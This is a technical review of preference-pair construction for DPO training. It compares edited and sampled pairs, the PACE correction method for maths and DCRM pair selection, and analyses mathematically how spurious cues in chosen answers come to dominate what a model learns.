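
The average over all 18 checkpoints is a fairer measure than the best one, because picking a checkpoint by its test score is a form of best-of-*n* sampling and raises the score. If the checkpoints were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and one standard deviation was 2 points for edits with APO-zero. The next table shows the average gains on MixEval-Hard. Its last two columns show the changes in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and in answer length, averaged over the two checkpoints that did best on MixEval-Hard.

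| Pairs and loss | June | August | AlpacaEval 2 | Added characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, DPO | −1.68 | 2.77 | 2.65 | 966 |
| Own samples, DPO | 0.56 | 2.71 | 4.98 | 341 |
| Edits, APO-zero | 2.93 | 4.39 | 5.08 | 520 |
| Own samples, APO-zero | 0.02 | 2.19 | 5.51 | 484 |
| Own samples, APO-down | 1.60 | 3.06 | 7.63 | 386 |

When each dataset is used with its best loss, models trained on the edits score 1.3 points higher than models trained on the samples in both months. This gap is smaller than the 3-point one but more consistent. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges open-ended answers, models trained on the samples score about 2.5 points higher. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give that test less weight because it has no known answers and may not adjust properly for length when a model always writes long answers.

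With APO-zero, length can't explain much of the lead that training on edits had over training on judged samples, since both models' answers grew by about 500 characters. Length could explain more of the lead with DPO, where training on edits lengthened answers by almost three times as much as training on judged samples.

MixEval-Hard's June version has 988 questions, so a 3-point lead is about 30 questions. Just over half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the score rose from 34.3 to 49.2. It isn't obvious why learning from small corrections should help a model most with trivia. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the score fell from 43.7 to 39.0. Judged samples did better than edits on MMLU and on reading comprehension.

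GPT-4 Turbo wrote part of every chosen answer in the edited pairs but none of the text in the judged pairs. The judged pairs were nearly as similar as the edited ones, so similarity alone can hardly explain the difference in their results. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge is the obvious alternative explanation. The fresh answers control for that knowledge, but their wording is much further from Llama's. The experiment has no dataset in which Llama revises its own answers, which would keep the similarity and remove GPT-4 Turbo's help.

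Other work suggests that it matters a great deal who writes the chosen answer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of making chosen answers for safety training. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training it to prefer them with DPO made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The developers had neither problem when they used a system prompt to get the model to write the refusals itself. Huang and Goyal found a similar problem in mathematics. They paired human solutions with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own, and after DPO the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The trained model repeated itself and wrote nonsensical calculations.

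Two smaller details also complicate the comparison. Filtering left 29,000 edited pairs and 32,000 judged ones, which puts the edits at a slight disadvantage. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cut every answer off at 512 tokens, so training left out any correction after that point.

### Correcting failed attempts at maths problems

A model can correct its own work more reliably if it knows the right answer. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use this to replace large batches of samples in mathematics. Their method, called PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), treats each problem as follows:

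1. Sample two solutions and compare their final answers with the known one.
2. If both are right, skip the problem. If one is right and one wrong, pair them.
3. If both are wrong, show the model a failed attempt and the correct final answer, and ask it for a correct solution.
4. Remove the final answer from the new solution and have the model complete it again from the reasoning alone. Keep the solution only if it still arrives at the right answer.
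5. Pair the corrected solution with a failed attempt.

Step 4 guards against solutions whose reasoning is unrelated to the answer, since the model could have copied the answer from the prompt.

These corrections are looser than CLAIR's. The prompt calls for a correct solution but includes no instruction to keep any of the original text. According to the paper's pseudocode, the rejected answer is whichever failed attempt has the higher probability under the model, so it isn't always the one the model corrected. The pairs are still close in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between their sentence embeddings.

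Rao and colleagues trained three models with the ordinary DPO loss, in four rounds of 40,000 problems each. For comparison, they also sampled 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions per problem and paired a correct one with a random failure. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks:

| Source of pairs | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
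| 2 samples | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 samples | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 samples | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 samples | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

PACE did about as well as best-versus-worst sampling with 16 samples, or better, in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. But only the comparison with two samples isolates the effect of the corrections, and there PACE gained 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 points. With standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 over three random seeds, this advantage is small, but it appears in all three models.

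For Llama, most of PACE's lead over 16-sample training has little to do with correction, since training on two samples without correction also beat 16 samples by a full point. PACE produced only about 950 more pairs per round than two-sample training, which suggests that around 15% of its pairs were corrections. By the same estimate, more than 60% of its pairs were corrections for the Qwen models.

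Sampling more solutions did beat PACE in one test, on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. When the model answered without a long chain of reasoning, sampling 16 solutions scored 36.3 and PACE scored 34.1. With reasoning turned on, PACE scored 40.6, the same as the best sampling run.

Rao and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones Llama needed:

| Version of PACE | Average score |
|---|---|
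| Full method | 22.2 |
| Model sees the right answer but not the failed attempt | 18.0 |
| Corrected solution paired with a random failure | 19.8 |
| No check on the reasoning | 21.0 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 11.0 |

The second and third rows are better evidence that close pairs help than anything in the CLAIR experiment, because the model being trained wrote every answer. Pairing a correction with an unrelated failure lowered performance by 2.4 points. Hiding the failed attempt lowered it by 4.2 points, which is surprisingly large if corrections made up only 15% of the data.

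#### Why rare successes are suspect

The argument against large batches is that a checker which looks only at the final answer sometimes passes a bad solution. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model solves a problem properly and $\epsilon$ the probability that the checker passes a faulty solution. By Bayes' theorem, the share of passed solutions that are faulty is

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

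Suppose the checker passes 5% of faulty solutions. If half of the model's solutions to a problem are sound, about 5% of those that pass are faulty, but if only one in 20 is sound, nearly half of those that pass are faulty. Sampling more solutions brings in more problems that the model rarely solves.

Rao and colleagues had three mathematics PhDs read solutions by Qwen3-8B that the checker had passed, 100 from each of three groups based on how many attempts the model had needed. The PhDs rejected 28% of the solutions that took one or two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. In the paper's examples, some solutions that the checker passed turn into gibberish but still end with the right number, so DPO would treat them as chosen answers.

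The PhDs read only sampled solutions, so their figures don't show that corrected solutions contain fewer errors. A model given the final answer can easily make up reasoning for it, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some corrected solutions still contain minor logical errors.

Another test of the methods used false labels, with 0 replacing the correct answer in 20% of the problems. With 16 samples, the model found a solution matching a false label 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% for PACE and 4.3% for two samples. After four rounds, Llama scored highest with PACE (20.4), followed by 16 samples (19.1) and two samples (12.7). Matching false labels can't fully explain these scores, because using two samples produced the fewest matches but also the lowest score.

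Their other argument concerns how far training moves the model. To raise the success rate on a problem from $\alpha$ to $\eta$, the model must move away from the reference model by at least

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \eta \log\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two distributions. If the model succeeds once in $N$ attempts, the bound grows roughly as $\eta \log N$. This is correct, but it is no argument for corrections, because the bound depends only on how hard the problem is and how much the model improves. A corrected solution to a problem that the model nearly always fails has the same minimum cost as a lucky sample. In the measurements, PACE moved Llama about as far as two samples did (0.0029 against 0.0031), and 16 samples moved it 0.0071.

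### Choosing sampled pairs that resemble edits

Rao and colleagues tested only mathematics and left open-ended tasks to future work. No published study appears to have compared corrected answers with best-versus-worst sampling on open-ended tasks using the same loss for both. The closest evidence comes from Huang and Goyal, who looked for pairs of sampled answers that were already similar instead of using a reviser.

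They score each pair by its *distance-calibrated reward margin* (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the answers in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The numerator represents the differences the developer wants, and the denominator represents all the differences.

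For example, suppose one pair has a reward margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100, and another has 0.03, 250 and 50. Best-versus-worst sampling would select the first pair because its margin is wider. DCRM is higher for the second, at about 0.000025 versus 0.000020, because its margin is larger relative to the differences between its answers.

Huang and Goyal sampled five answers to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with ArmoRM. From the same five answers, they took either the highest- and lowest-scored or the pair with the highest DCRM, a method they call best-of-$N^2$ pairing. They then trained each model with DPO. The win rates are length-controlled figures from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

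| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst | Highest DCRM | Edit distance, best and worst | Edit distance, highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 427 | 370 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.8% | 24.8% | 434 | 356 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 16.1% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 229 | 197 |

Choosing closer pairs helped two of the three models by one or two points. The gains were larger when Mistral-7B had written the answers, with DCRM raising the win rate by 1.9 points for Llama-2, 2.3 for Llama-3.2 and 3.8 for Gemma. Off-policy answers like these probably differ more to begin with, so there is more to gain from selection.

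The selected pairs still differ far more than an answer and its edited version would. Their edit distances are only 13–18% shorter than those of the best and worst answers, and two answers that differ by 356 tokens have very different wording. The selection also removed few irrelevant differences. Huang and Goyal had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. For Llama-3.2, 43.3% of the differences named in the best-and-worst pairs were improvements in a quality that mattered, such as helpfulness or correctness, compared with 44.8% in the pairs selected with DCRM. For Llama-2, the percentage was slightly lower with DCRM.

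Closeness doesn't help unless the two answers also differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward margin from their formula and took the closest pair, Llama-2's win rate was only 14.8%. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that pairs with small reward margins train models poorly. Dropping the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the scores on two other chat tests, so it isn't clear that edit distance belongs in the formula.

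Across the training runs, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward margin, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. DCRM, which combines these three measures, therefore predicts the improvement slightly better than any one of them. On MT-Bench, the correlation between DCRM and improvement was only 0.20.

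*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats pair selection as a problem of experimental design. Ten sampled answers can form 45 different pairs. When a judge can compare only some of them, the aim is to choose the pairs that would most improve the trained model. DCRM can't reduce judging in this way because it needs a reward for every answer before it can choose a pair.

### Which tasks suit which method

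Editing suits answers that have the right plan but a wrong detail, such as a miscounted table or a bad step in a calculation. When a task has separate steps, sampling can isolate a detail just as well. *What Broke & Why* describes how to do this for agents that operate web pages. The developer finds two attempts that reached the same page and then acted differently, such as one that set a ticket's priority to "High" and one that set it to "Low". The shared page and goal become the prompt, the action that passed an automatic check is chosen, and the one that failed is rejected. The developer doesn't need written corrections, but does need enough attempts for some of them to reach the same page.

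Sampling is the natural choice when good and bad answers differ in their whole approach, since small corrections don't change the approach, provided the model sometimes takes the better one.

For problems with checkable answers, the results from PACE favour starting with a few samples and correcting answers only for the problems that the model fails. Knowing the correct answer makes up for not having a stronger reviser. Matching the final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, so a developer who also wants good proofs needs a stricter check.

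The results on open-ended tasks are less clear. Edits did better on MixEval-Hard when used with APO-zero and a much stronger reviser, while judged samples did better on AlpacaEval 2. A developer with only a reward model and plain DPO should probably use samples, pairing more similar answers when this gives up little reward. A developer with a strong reviser can try edits, but should then use a loss that raises the probability of the chosen answers.

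The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a single DPO stage in which the method of building preference pairs varied by task. For writing, a reward model scored sampled answers. For following precise instructions, people built and labelled the pairs. For safety, the chosen answers were refusals that the model itself had been prompted to write.

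## How a cue can take the place of the intended preference

When the chosen answers share a cue, such as an opening phrase or extra length, a model trained with DPO can learn the cue instead of the quality the developer wanted. The training loss may fall just as far either way.

### Two rules that fit the same pairs

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer questions about documents. If the document contains the answer, the model should give it plainly. If it doesn't, the model should admit that it doesn't know. At the moment the model makes up missing facts and is evasive about facts that are there. A reviser corrects its answers, but opens every correction with "To be precise". For a museum leaflet that lists Saturday hours but not Sunday hours, two of the pairs might be:

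| Question | Rejected answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| When does the museum close on Sunday? | It closes at 4 pm. | To be precise, the leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours. |
| When does the museum close on Saturday? | The leaflet doesn't seem to say. | To be precise, it closes at 5 pm. |

The developer's rule, "prefer the answer that fits the document", selects the chosen answer in both pairs. So does the rule "prefer the answer that opens with 'To be precise'". If the reviser makes thousands more pairs in the same way, both rules will still select the chosen answer in every pair.

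The two rules give different results only for answers that aren't in the training set. For the Sunday question, the developer's rule picks the honest answer, "The leaflet doesn't give Sunday hours", while the opening rule picks "To be precise, it closes at 4 pm", which gives an invented closing time.

A model could in principle learn both rules, becoming honest and also habitually using the phrase. But learning the phrase weakens the training signal for honesty, because the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, regardless of what makes it grow. If the phrase alone brings the margin to 4, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.018, and the pair pushes the model towards honesty about 28 times more weakly than it did at first.

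### Core features, cues and the preference boundary

A *core feature* is a property that the preference is meant to depend on, here the fit between the answer and the document. A cue also predicts which answer was chosen, but changing only the cue shouldn't change the preference. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls this requirement causal invariance. "To be precise" is a cue because a judge who follows the developer's rule would rank the two answers the same way if the phrase were deleted.

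The *preference boundary* is the line between cases that call for one behaviour and similar cases that call for another. In the example, it separates documents that lack the answer from documents that contain it. Suppose the reviser corrects only invented facts, so that every pair comes from a document without the answer. Every chosen answer then admits ignorance and every rejected answer invents a fact, so the rule "always admit ignorance" fits the data perfectly. A model that learned this rule would say it doesn't know the Saturday hours even when the document contains them.

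*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning models to abstain, which some researchers do with DPO, can make them overly conservative. Adding pairs that prefer an answer over an admission of ignorance, for questions the model can answer, means that always admitting ignorance no longer fits the data. But if the reviser writes "To be precise" in the preferred responses both to these questions and to ones the model can't answer, the model can still learn to favor that phrase.

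A developer also has to decide what counts as admitting ignorance. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, which covers 700 of the questions. The answers to the other 300 come from pages created later. One of those 300 questions is how much protection copper horse armour gives. Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists, so it would give 0 points of protection.

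Thakur and colleagues don't count this denial as admitting ignorance, because the model couldn't know whether the item had been added since. Pairs whose rejected answers all contain invented figures wouldn't teach a model to avoid such denials. The benchmark also reports how often each model attempts the answerable questions, so a model that always admitted ignorance would score zero on that measure despite a perfect score on the other.

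#### Label noise

Labelling mistakes can create a cue when they follow a pattern. If a careless judge swaps some labels at random, the mistakes largely cancel out, but if the judge errs more often when the worse answer is longer, the mistakes favour length. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, in discussing reward models, that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label noise but that ordinary training doesn't remove a systematic bias. In its example, the chance of preferring one kind of answer rises only from 50% to 53%, but if this shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, that kind of answer gains a consistent advantage.

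#### Style preferences

Style can also be part of what the developer wants. Someone building a legal assistant might want it to sound precise, and then a precise tone is a core feature. The labels can't settle the question, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved. They model judge $k$ as preferring answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with log-odds

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k\,(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

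where $r$ is true quality, $\delta$ is 1 if the answer has some attribute and 0 if not, and $\theta_k$ is the judge's bias towards the attribute. Now add a constant $c$ to the quality of every answer with the attribute, and subtract $c$ from every judge's bias. The log-odds don't change, so no amount of voting can distinguish an attribute that makes answers better from one that all the judges happen to like. Votes reveal only how the judges differ from one another. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the developer has to make a normative choice about how much of a shared preference to keep.

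### DPO as logistic regression

In the museum example, the two rules fit the pairs equally well, so the pairs alone don't determine which one the model learns. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in the more common case where neither the core features nor the cues predict every choice.

Their theory describes each answer by a list of numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, which contains both core features and cues. The model is *log-linear*, meaning that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant for the prompt:

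$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

Write $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ for the change in the weights since the start of training, and $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ for the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The constants cancel and the DPO loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta \cdot \Delta\phi\big)$$

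This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of its inputs. Here the inputs are the feature differences, and nothing in the formula distinguishes core features from cues.

**The first step.** Before training, $\tilde\theta$ is zero and every pair has a gradient weight of one half. The average gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L = -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$$

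Each feature gains weight in proportion to its average difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the phrase is more common in chosen answers, the model starts learning it at the first update.

**The equilibrium.** Later updates could in principle undo this, so Moya and colleagues also work out where training settles. For small margins, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$, which gives

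$$\nabla L \approx -\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \tfrac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average product of every two feature differences, so it records which features tend to differ together. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

### A calculation with one core feature and one cue

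Suppose the answers in each pair differ in only two features, the core feature and the cue. Each difference is +1 when the feature favours the chosen answer and −1 when it favours the rejected one. The core feature favours the chosen answer in only 80% of pairs, because the reviser sometimes makes an answer worse. The cue favours the chosen answer in 90% of pairs, independently of the core feature. In the other 10%, only the original answer contains the phrase.

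The average differences are $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ for the core feature and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ for the cue. Each squared difference is always 1. Because the features are independent, the average of their product is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. Writing $v_c$ and $v_s$ for the weights of the core feature and the cue, with the factor $2/\beta$ taken out, the equilibrium equation becomes

$$v_c + 0.48\,v_s = 0.6$$
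$$0.48\,v_c + v_s = 0.8$$

The solution is $v_c \approx 0.28$ for the core feature and $v_s \approx 0.67$ for the cue. The cue's average difference is only a third larger than the core feature's, but its weight is 2.4 times as large.

The gap comes from the 26% of pairs in which the two features disagree. The cue favours the chosen answer in most of these pairs (18% of the data) and the core feature does in the rest (8%), so a model trained to predict the choices does better by following the cue. After training, the model ranks all of these pairs by the cue. It ranks 90% of the training pairs correctly, while a model that used only the core feature would rank 80% correctly.

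If the reviser added the phrase to every chosen answer and no rejected answer had it, the cue's weight would be 1 and the core feature's would be 0, even though the core feature still favours the chosen answer in 80% of pairs.

In the museum example, the core feature also predicts the preferred answer perfectly. The two equations are then identical, and they require only that the weights add up to 1. Gradient descent from the reference model splits the weight evenly between two features of equal size. If the cue's difference were twice as large as the core feature's, the cue would supply 80% of the margin. Among rules that fit equally well, training therefore gives the most influence to the feature that differs most strongly in the model's representation, which could plausibly be a fixed opening phrase.

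Random label noise has a different effect in this calculation. Swapping 10% of the labels multiplies both average differences by 0.8 and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, so both weights shrink by a fifth, to 0.22 and 0.53, and their ratio stays the same.

### How a cue gains weight

For two features of this kind, with $\rho$ the average product of their differences, the cue's weight is

$$v_s = \frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

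Moya and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of features. Either a nonzero $\mu_s$ or a nonzero $\rho$ is enough on its own to give the cue nonzero weight "generically", that is, unless the terms happen to cancel exactly.

One way a cue can take the place of the intended preference is through a *mean difference*, where the cue is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. This is enough even if the cue is unrelated to the core feature. The experiment by Geng and colleagues that produced runaway bold headings is an extreme case, since every chosen answer had one more heading than the rejected one.

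The other route is *correlation with a core feature*, which works even if the cue is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. With $\mu_s = 0$, $\mu_c = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.4$, the cue's weight is −0.29. Moya and colleagues describe this as weight leaking from the core feature into the cue, which is slightly misleading because the leaked weight has the opposite sign. If the phrase tends to accompany good answers, but answers with the phrase aren't chosen more often, the regression gives the phrase a negative weight and the model learns to avoid it.

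In the worked calculation, the mean difference adds 1.04 to the cue's weight and the correlation term subtracts 0.37, leaving 0.67. The correlation term isn't zero, even though the features are independent, because the entries of $\Sigma$ are average products with no means subtracted.

#### When the two routes cancel

The cue gets no weight when $\mu_s = \rho\,\mu_c$, meaning it is more common in chosen answers only to the extent that it accompanies the core feature. This exception matters because it holds if the judges ignore the cue.

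Suppose people choose the answer with the core feature 80% of the time and ignore the phrase, which accompanies the core feature with $\rho = 0.48$. The phrase then points to the chosen answer in 64% of pairs, but its weight at equilibrium is zero. More generally, if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and depend only on core features that the model also has, logistic regression with enough data recovers the true weights, including those that are zero. Moya and colleagues assume that changing a cue doesn't change people's preferences, so this result also applies to their ideal judge if that judge follows Bradley–Terry.

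In one simulation, the judge used only the core features, which were correlated with the cues. The cues gained weight early in training and then slowly lost some of it, but they still had more weight than predicted when training stopped.

A model will keep relying on a cue that correlates with quality only if the cue still helps predict the choice after the model has taken the core features into account. This can happen if the reviser adds the cue to good and bad corrections alike, if the judge favors it, or if the model measures the core feature imprecisely and the cue makes up for it. Stopping training early also favors the cue, because the first updates follow the average differences between chosen and rejected answers, and only later updates adjust for the cue's overlap with the core features. DPO runs are often short, so this may matter a good deal.

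The same equations apply to the preference boundary, with "admits ignorance" as a feature and a chosen answer that always fits the document. If 90% of the pairs come from documents that lack the answer, admitting ignorance has an average difference of 0.8, so the first updates push the model strongly towards it. At equilibrium its weight is zero, because the remaining 10% of pairs are enough to show that fit with the document is the better rule. With an even split, the average difference is zero and the first updates don't push the model towards admitting ignorance. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a model to decline unanswerable questions, kept answerable and unanswerable questions at about 1:1 in its SFT data to avoid this kind of bias.

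### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

Collecting more pairs gives better estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but it doesn't change their true values. With a hundred pairs made as described above, the weights would be somewhere near 0.28 and 0.67, and with a million they would be almost exactly those values.

The cue does no harm as long as it goes on predicting good answers. The damage comes when the model meets data in which it doesn't. For the worked calculation, with the core feature behaving as before, the figures are:

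| The cue in new data | Core part of average margin | Cue part | Average margin | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the better answer in 90% of pairs | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Favours it in 50% | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Favours it in 10% | 0.34 | −1.06 | −0.73 | 10% |

A model that used only the core feature would rank 80% of pairs correctly in all three rows. In the middle row, the average margin is still positive even though the model ranks pairs no better than chance, so the average hides some of the damage. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), measures reliance on cues by the average square of the cue's part of the margin, so positive and negative values can't cancel out.

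For the general case, Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall on new data into two parts:

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^*) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{estimation error}}_{\text{shrinks roughly as } 1/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $J_Q$ is the DPO objective on the new data (higher is better), $\theta_Q^*$ is the best set of weights for that data, and $\theta_{\text{train}}$ is the set of weights that training would reach with unlimited pairs of the original kind. Quadrupling the number of pairs $n$ roughly halves the estimation error, apart from a small part due to regularisation. It doesn't change the shift term, which doesn't contain $n$.

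They checked this with linear models trained on between 200 and 50,000 pairs. Accuracy on pairs like the training data rose slightly with more data. On pairs where the cues pointed the other way, it levelled off just below 50%, slightly worse than guessing.

Data in which the cue varies independently of the core feature does help. For example, Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in cues.

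### Small margins and fixed features

The equilibrium equation rests on two strong assumptions. The margins have to stay small, and the features themselves must not change during training.

The straight-line approximation to $\sigma$ is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. In the worked calculation, a pair in which both features favour the chosen answer has a margin of about 1.9, so the approximation is rough for that pair.

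At the exact minimum in this case, the core feature adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the margin and the cue adds $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, compared with 0.56 and 1.33 under the approximation. The cue's weight is therefore 1.6 times the core feature's, down from 2.4 times. The cue still outweighs the core feature whenever the two disagree, as the approximation predicts. Moya and colleagues also had runs in which the margins grew too large for the formula. In one of these, correcting for the flattening of $\sigma$ restored the agreement with theory.

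A more serious objection is that a language model computes its features with the same parameters that DPO trains, rather than having a fixed list of features with one adjustable weight for each. Training could therefore make the model better at recognising the core feature or worse at recognising the cue.

The log-linear theory also leaves out a difference in difficulty. Whether an answer fits the document depends on a combination of whether the answer admits ignorance and whether the document lacks the fact, while the phrase "To be precise" is visible in the answer alone. In the log-linear theory, someone has to supply the combination as a ready-made feature. A real network has to learn to compute it, which probably gives the phrase a further advantage. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) allows for such combinations in its own theory of reward models, where attributes are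 +1 or −1 and the reward can depend on their products.

The linear picture is exact at the first token where two answers differ and only approximate after that. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that, at this token, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two candidates is a linear function of the model's final hidden state. In the museum example, one answer begins with "To" and the other with "It" or "The", so the cue appears at the token where the linear picture is exact. Even there, training can change the hidden state.

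#### The neural-network test

Moya and colleagues answer the objection with an experiment in which the network has to learn its own features. Each simulated item had a hidden quality, and a simulated judge's choices depended only on that quality. They generated ten core features and eleven cues from the quality, then passed them all through a fixed random network that scrambled them. A second, trainable network received only the scrambled numbers and learned to score items from pairwise choices, using the same logistic loss.

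The network learned the cues anyway. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the cues agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. When the researchers reversed the relation between cues and quality, the network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't improve its accuracy. Adding ties raised the accuracy to about 70%.

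This shows that the problem doesn't depend on the features being fixed or visible. But the settings favored the cues. Judging by the published noise levels, one cue tracked quality much more closely than all ten core features together, so relying on it was the best way to predict the choices. The result illustrates well how a cue can fill in for a noisy core feature, but it is weaker evidence about cues that are no better than the core features. The network also scored items instead of writing text, though the same researchers found a similar weakness in a small language model choosing between hotels.

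#### Cues in language models that write text

The experiment by Ferrara and colleagues comes closer to ordinary DPO. They added a signature to the end of every answer in UltraFeedback. Each signature used a first name that studies of discrimination have coded as a woman's or a man's and as Black or white. Sixty simulated judges, biased towards some names, then voted on the pairs. The signature is a nearly pure cue because it has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

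Before DPO, the models signed with each kind of name about equally often. Afterwards the probability of the favoured kind was close to 1:

| Model | Woman's name, before | After DPO | Black-coded name, before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The judges' bias was much milder than that. One group of judges leaned against the Black-coded names, and when two answers differed only in the name, the one with a Black-coded name won about two-thirds of the time. DPO amplified that preference to near-certainty.

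The size of the jump follows from how DPO turns rewards into probabilities. A bonus $c$ for the cue in the implicit reward multiplies the odds of an answer with the cue over the same answer without it by $e^{c/\beta}$. A preference probability of two-thirds corresponds to a bonus of about 0.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that bonus multiplies the odds by about 1,100. A cue that only slightly improves the model's ranking of pairs can therefore dominate what it writes.

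Curci and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with less obvious cues. When one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, reward accuracy during training differed by about 27% from what they saw with a pool of models and a judge. They take this as a sign that DPO was learning to tell the two models apart.

But cues with similar statistics don't always have similar effects. Ferrara and colleagues also trained the two models on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments. The judges favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting almost equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, but its use of Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs.

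The implicit reward still reflected the formatting cue. The smaller model's accuracy in predicting held-out judgments was 6.6 percentage points higher on pairs that differed in formatting than on pairs that didn't. Moya and colleagues' theory is about the implicit reward, and it seems to be a better guide to which cues a model learns than to how often those cues appear in its writing.

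## Where cues come from: the writers and the judges

Cues get into preference pairs through the writers of the answers or the judge who picks between them. If a writer has a habit, such as ending with a summary, and supplies more of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones, that habit becomes a cue. A judge who prefers bold text creates a cue even when a single model wrote every answer.

### How well a cue predicts the chosen answer

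Suppose someone tries to guess the chosen answer in each pair by looking only for a cue. They pick the answer that has it, and toss a coin if both answers have it or neither does. Curci and colleagues give a formula for how often such guesses are right. If a share $p_w$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_l$ of the rejected answers have the cue, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_w - p_l\rvert$$

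The absolute value covers cues that are more common in rejected answers, where the guesser does better by picking the answer without the cue.

Their proof assumes that two models wrote the answers independently, which is false for a correction edit. But the formula doesn't need that assumption. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the cue, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected answer does. The guesser is right in all of the first group, wrong in all of the second, and right half the time in the rest:

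$$a + \tfrac12(1-a-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$$

Pairs in which both answers have the cue add equally to $p_w$ and $p_l$, so $a - b$ always equals $p_w - p_l$, however closely one answer follows the other. For example, if a reviser adds a closing summary to 40% of answers and never removes one, $p_w$ is 0.4 higher than $p_l$. The summary alone is then enough to pick the chosen answer 70% of the time.

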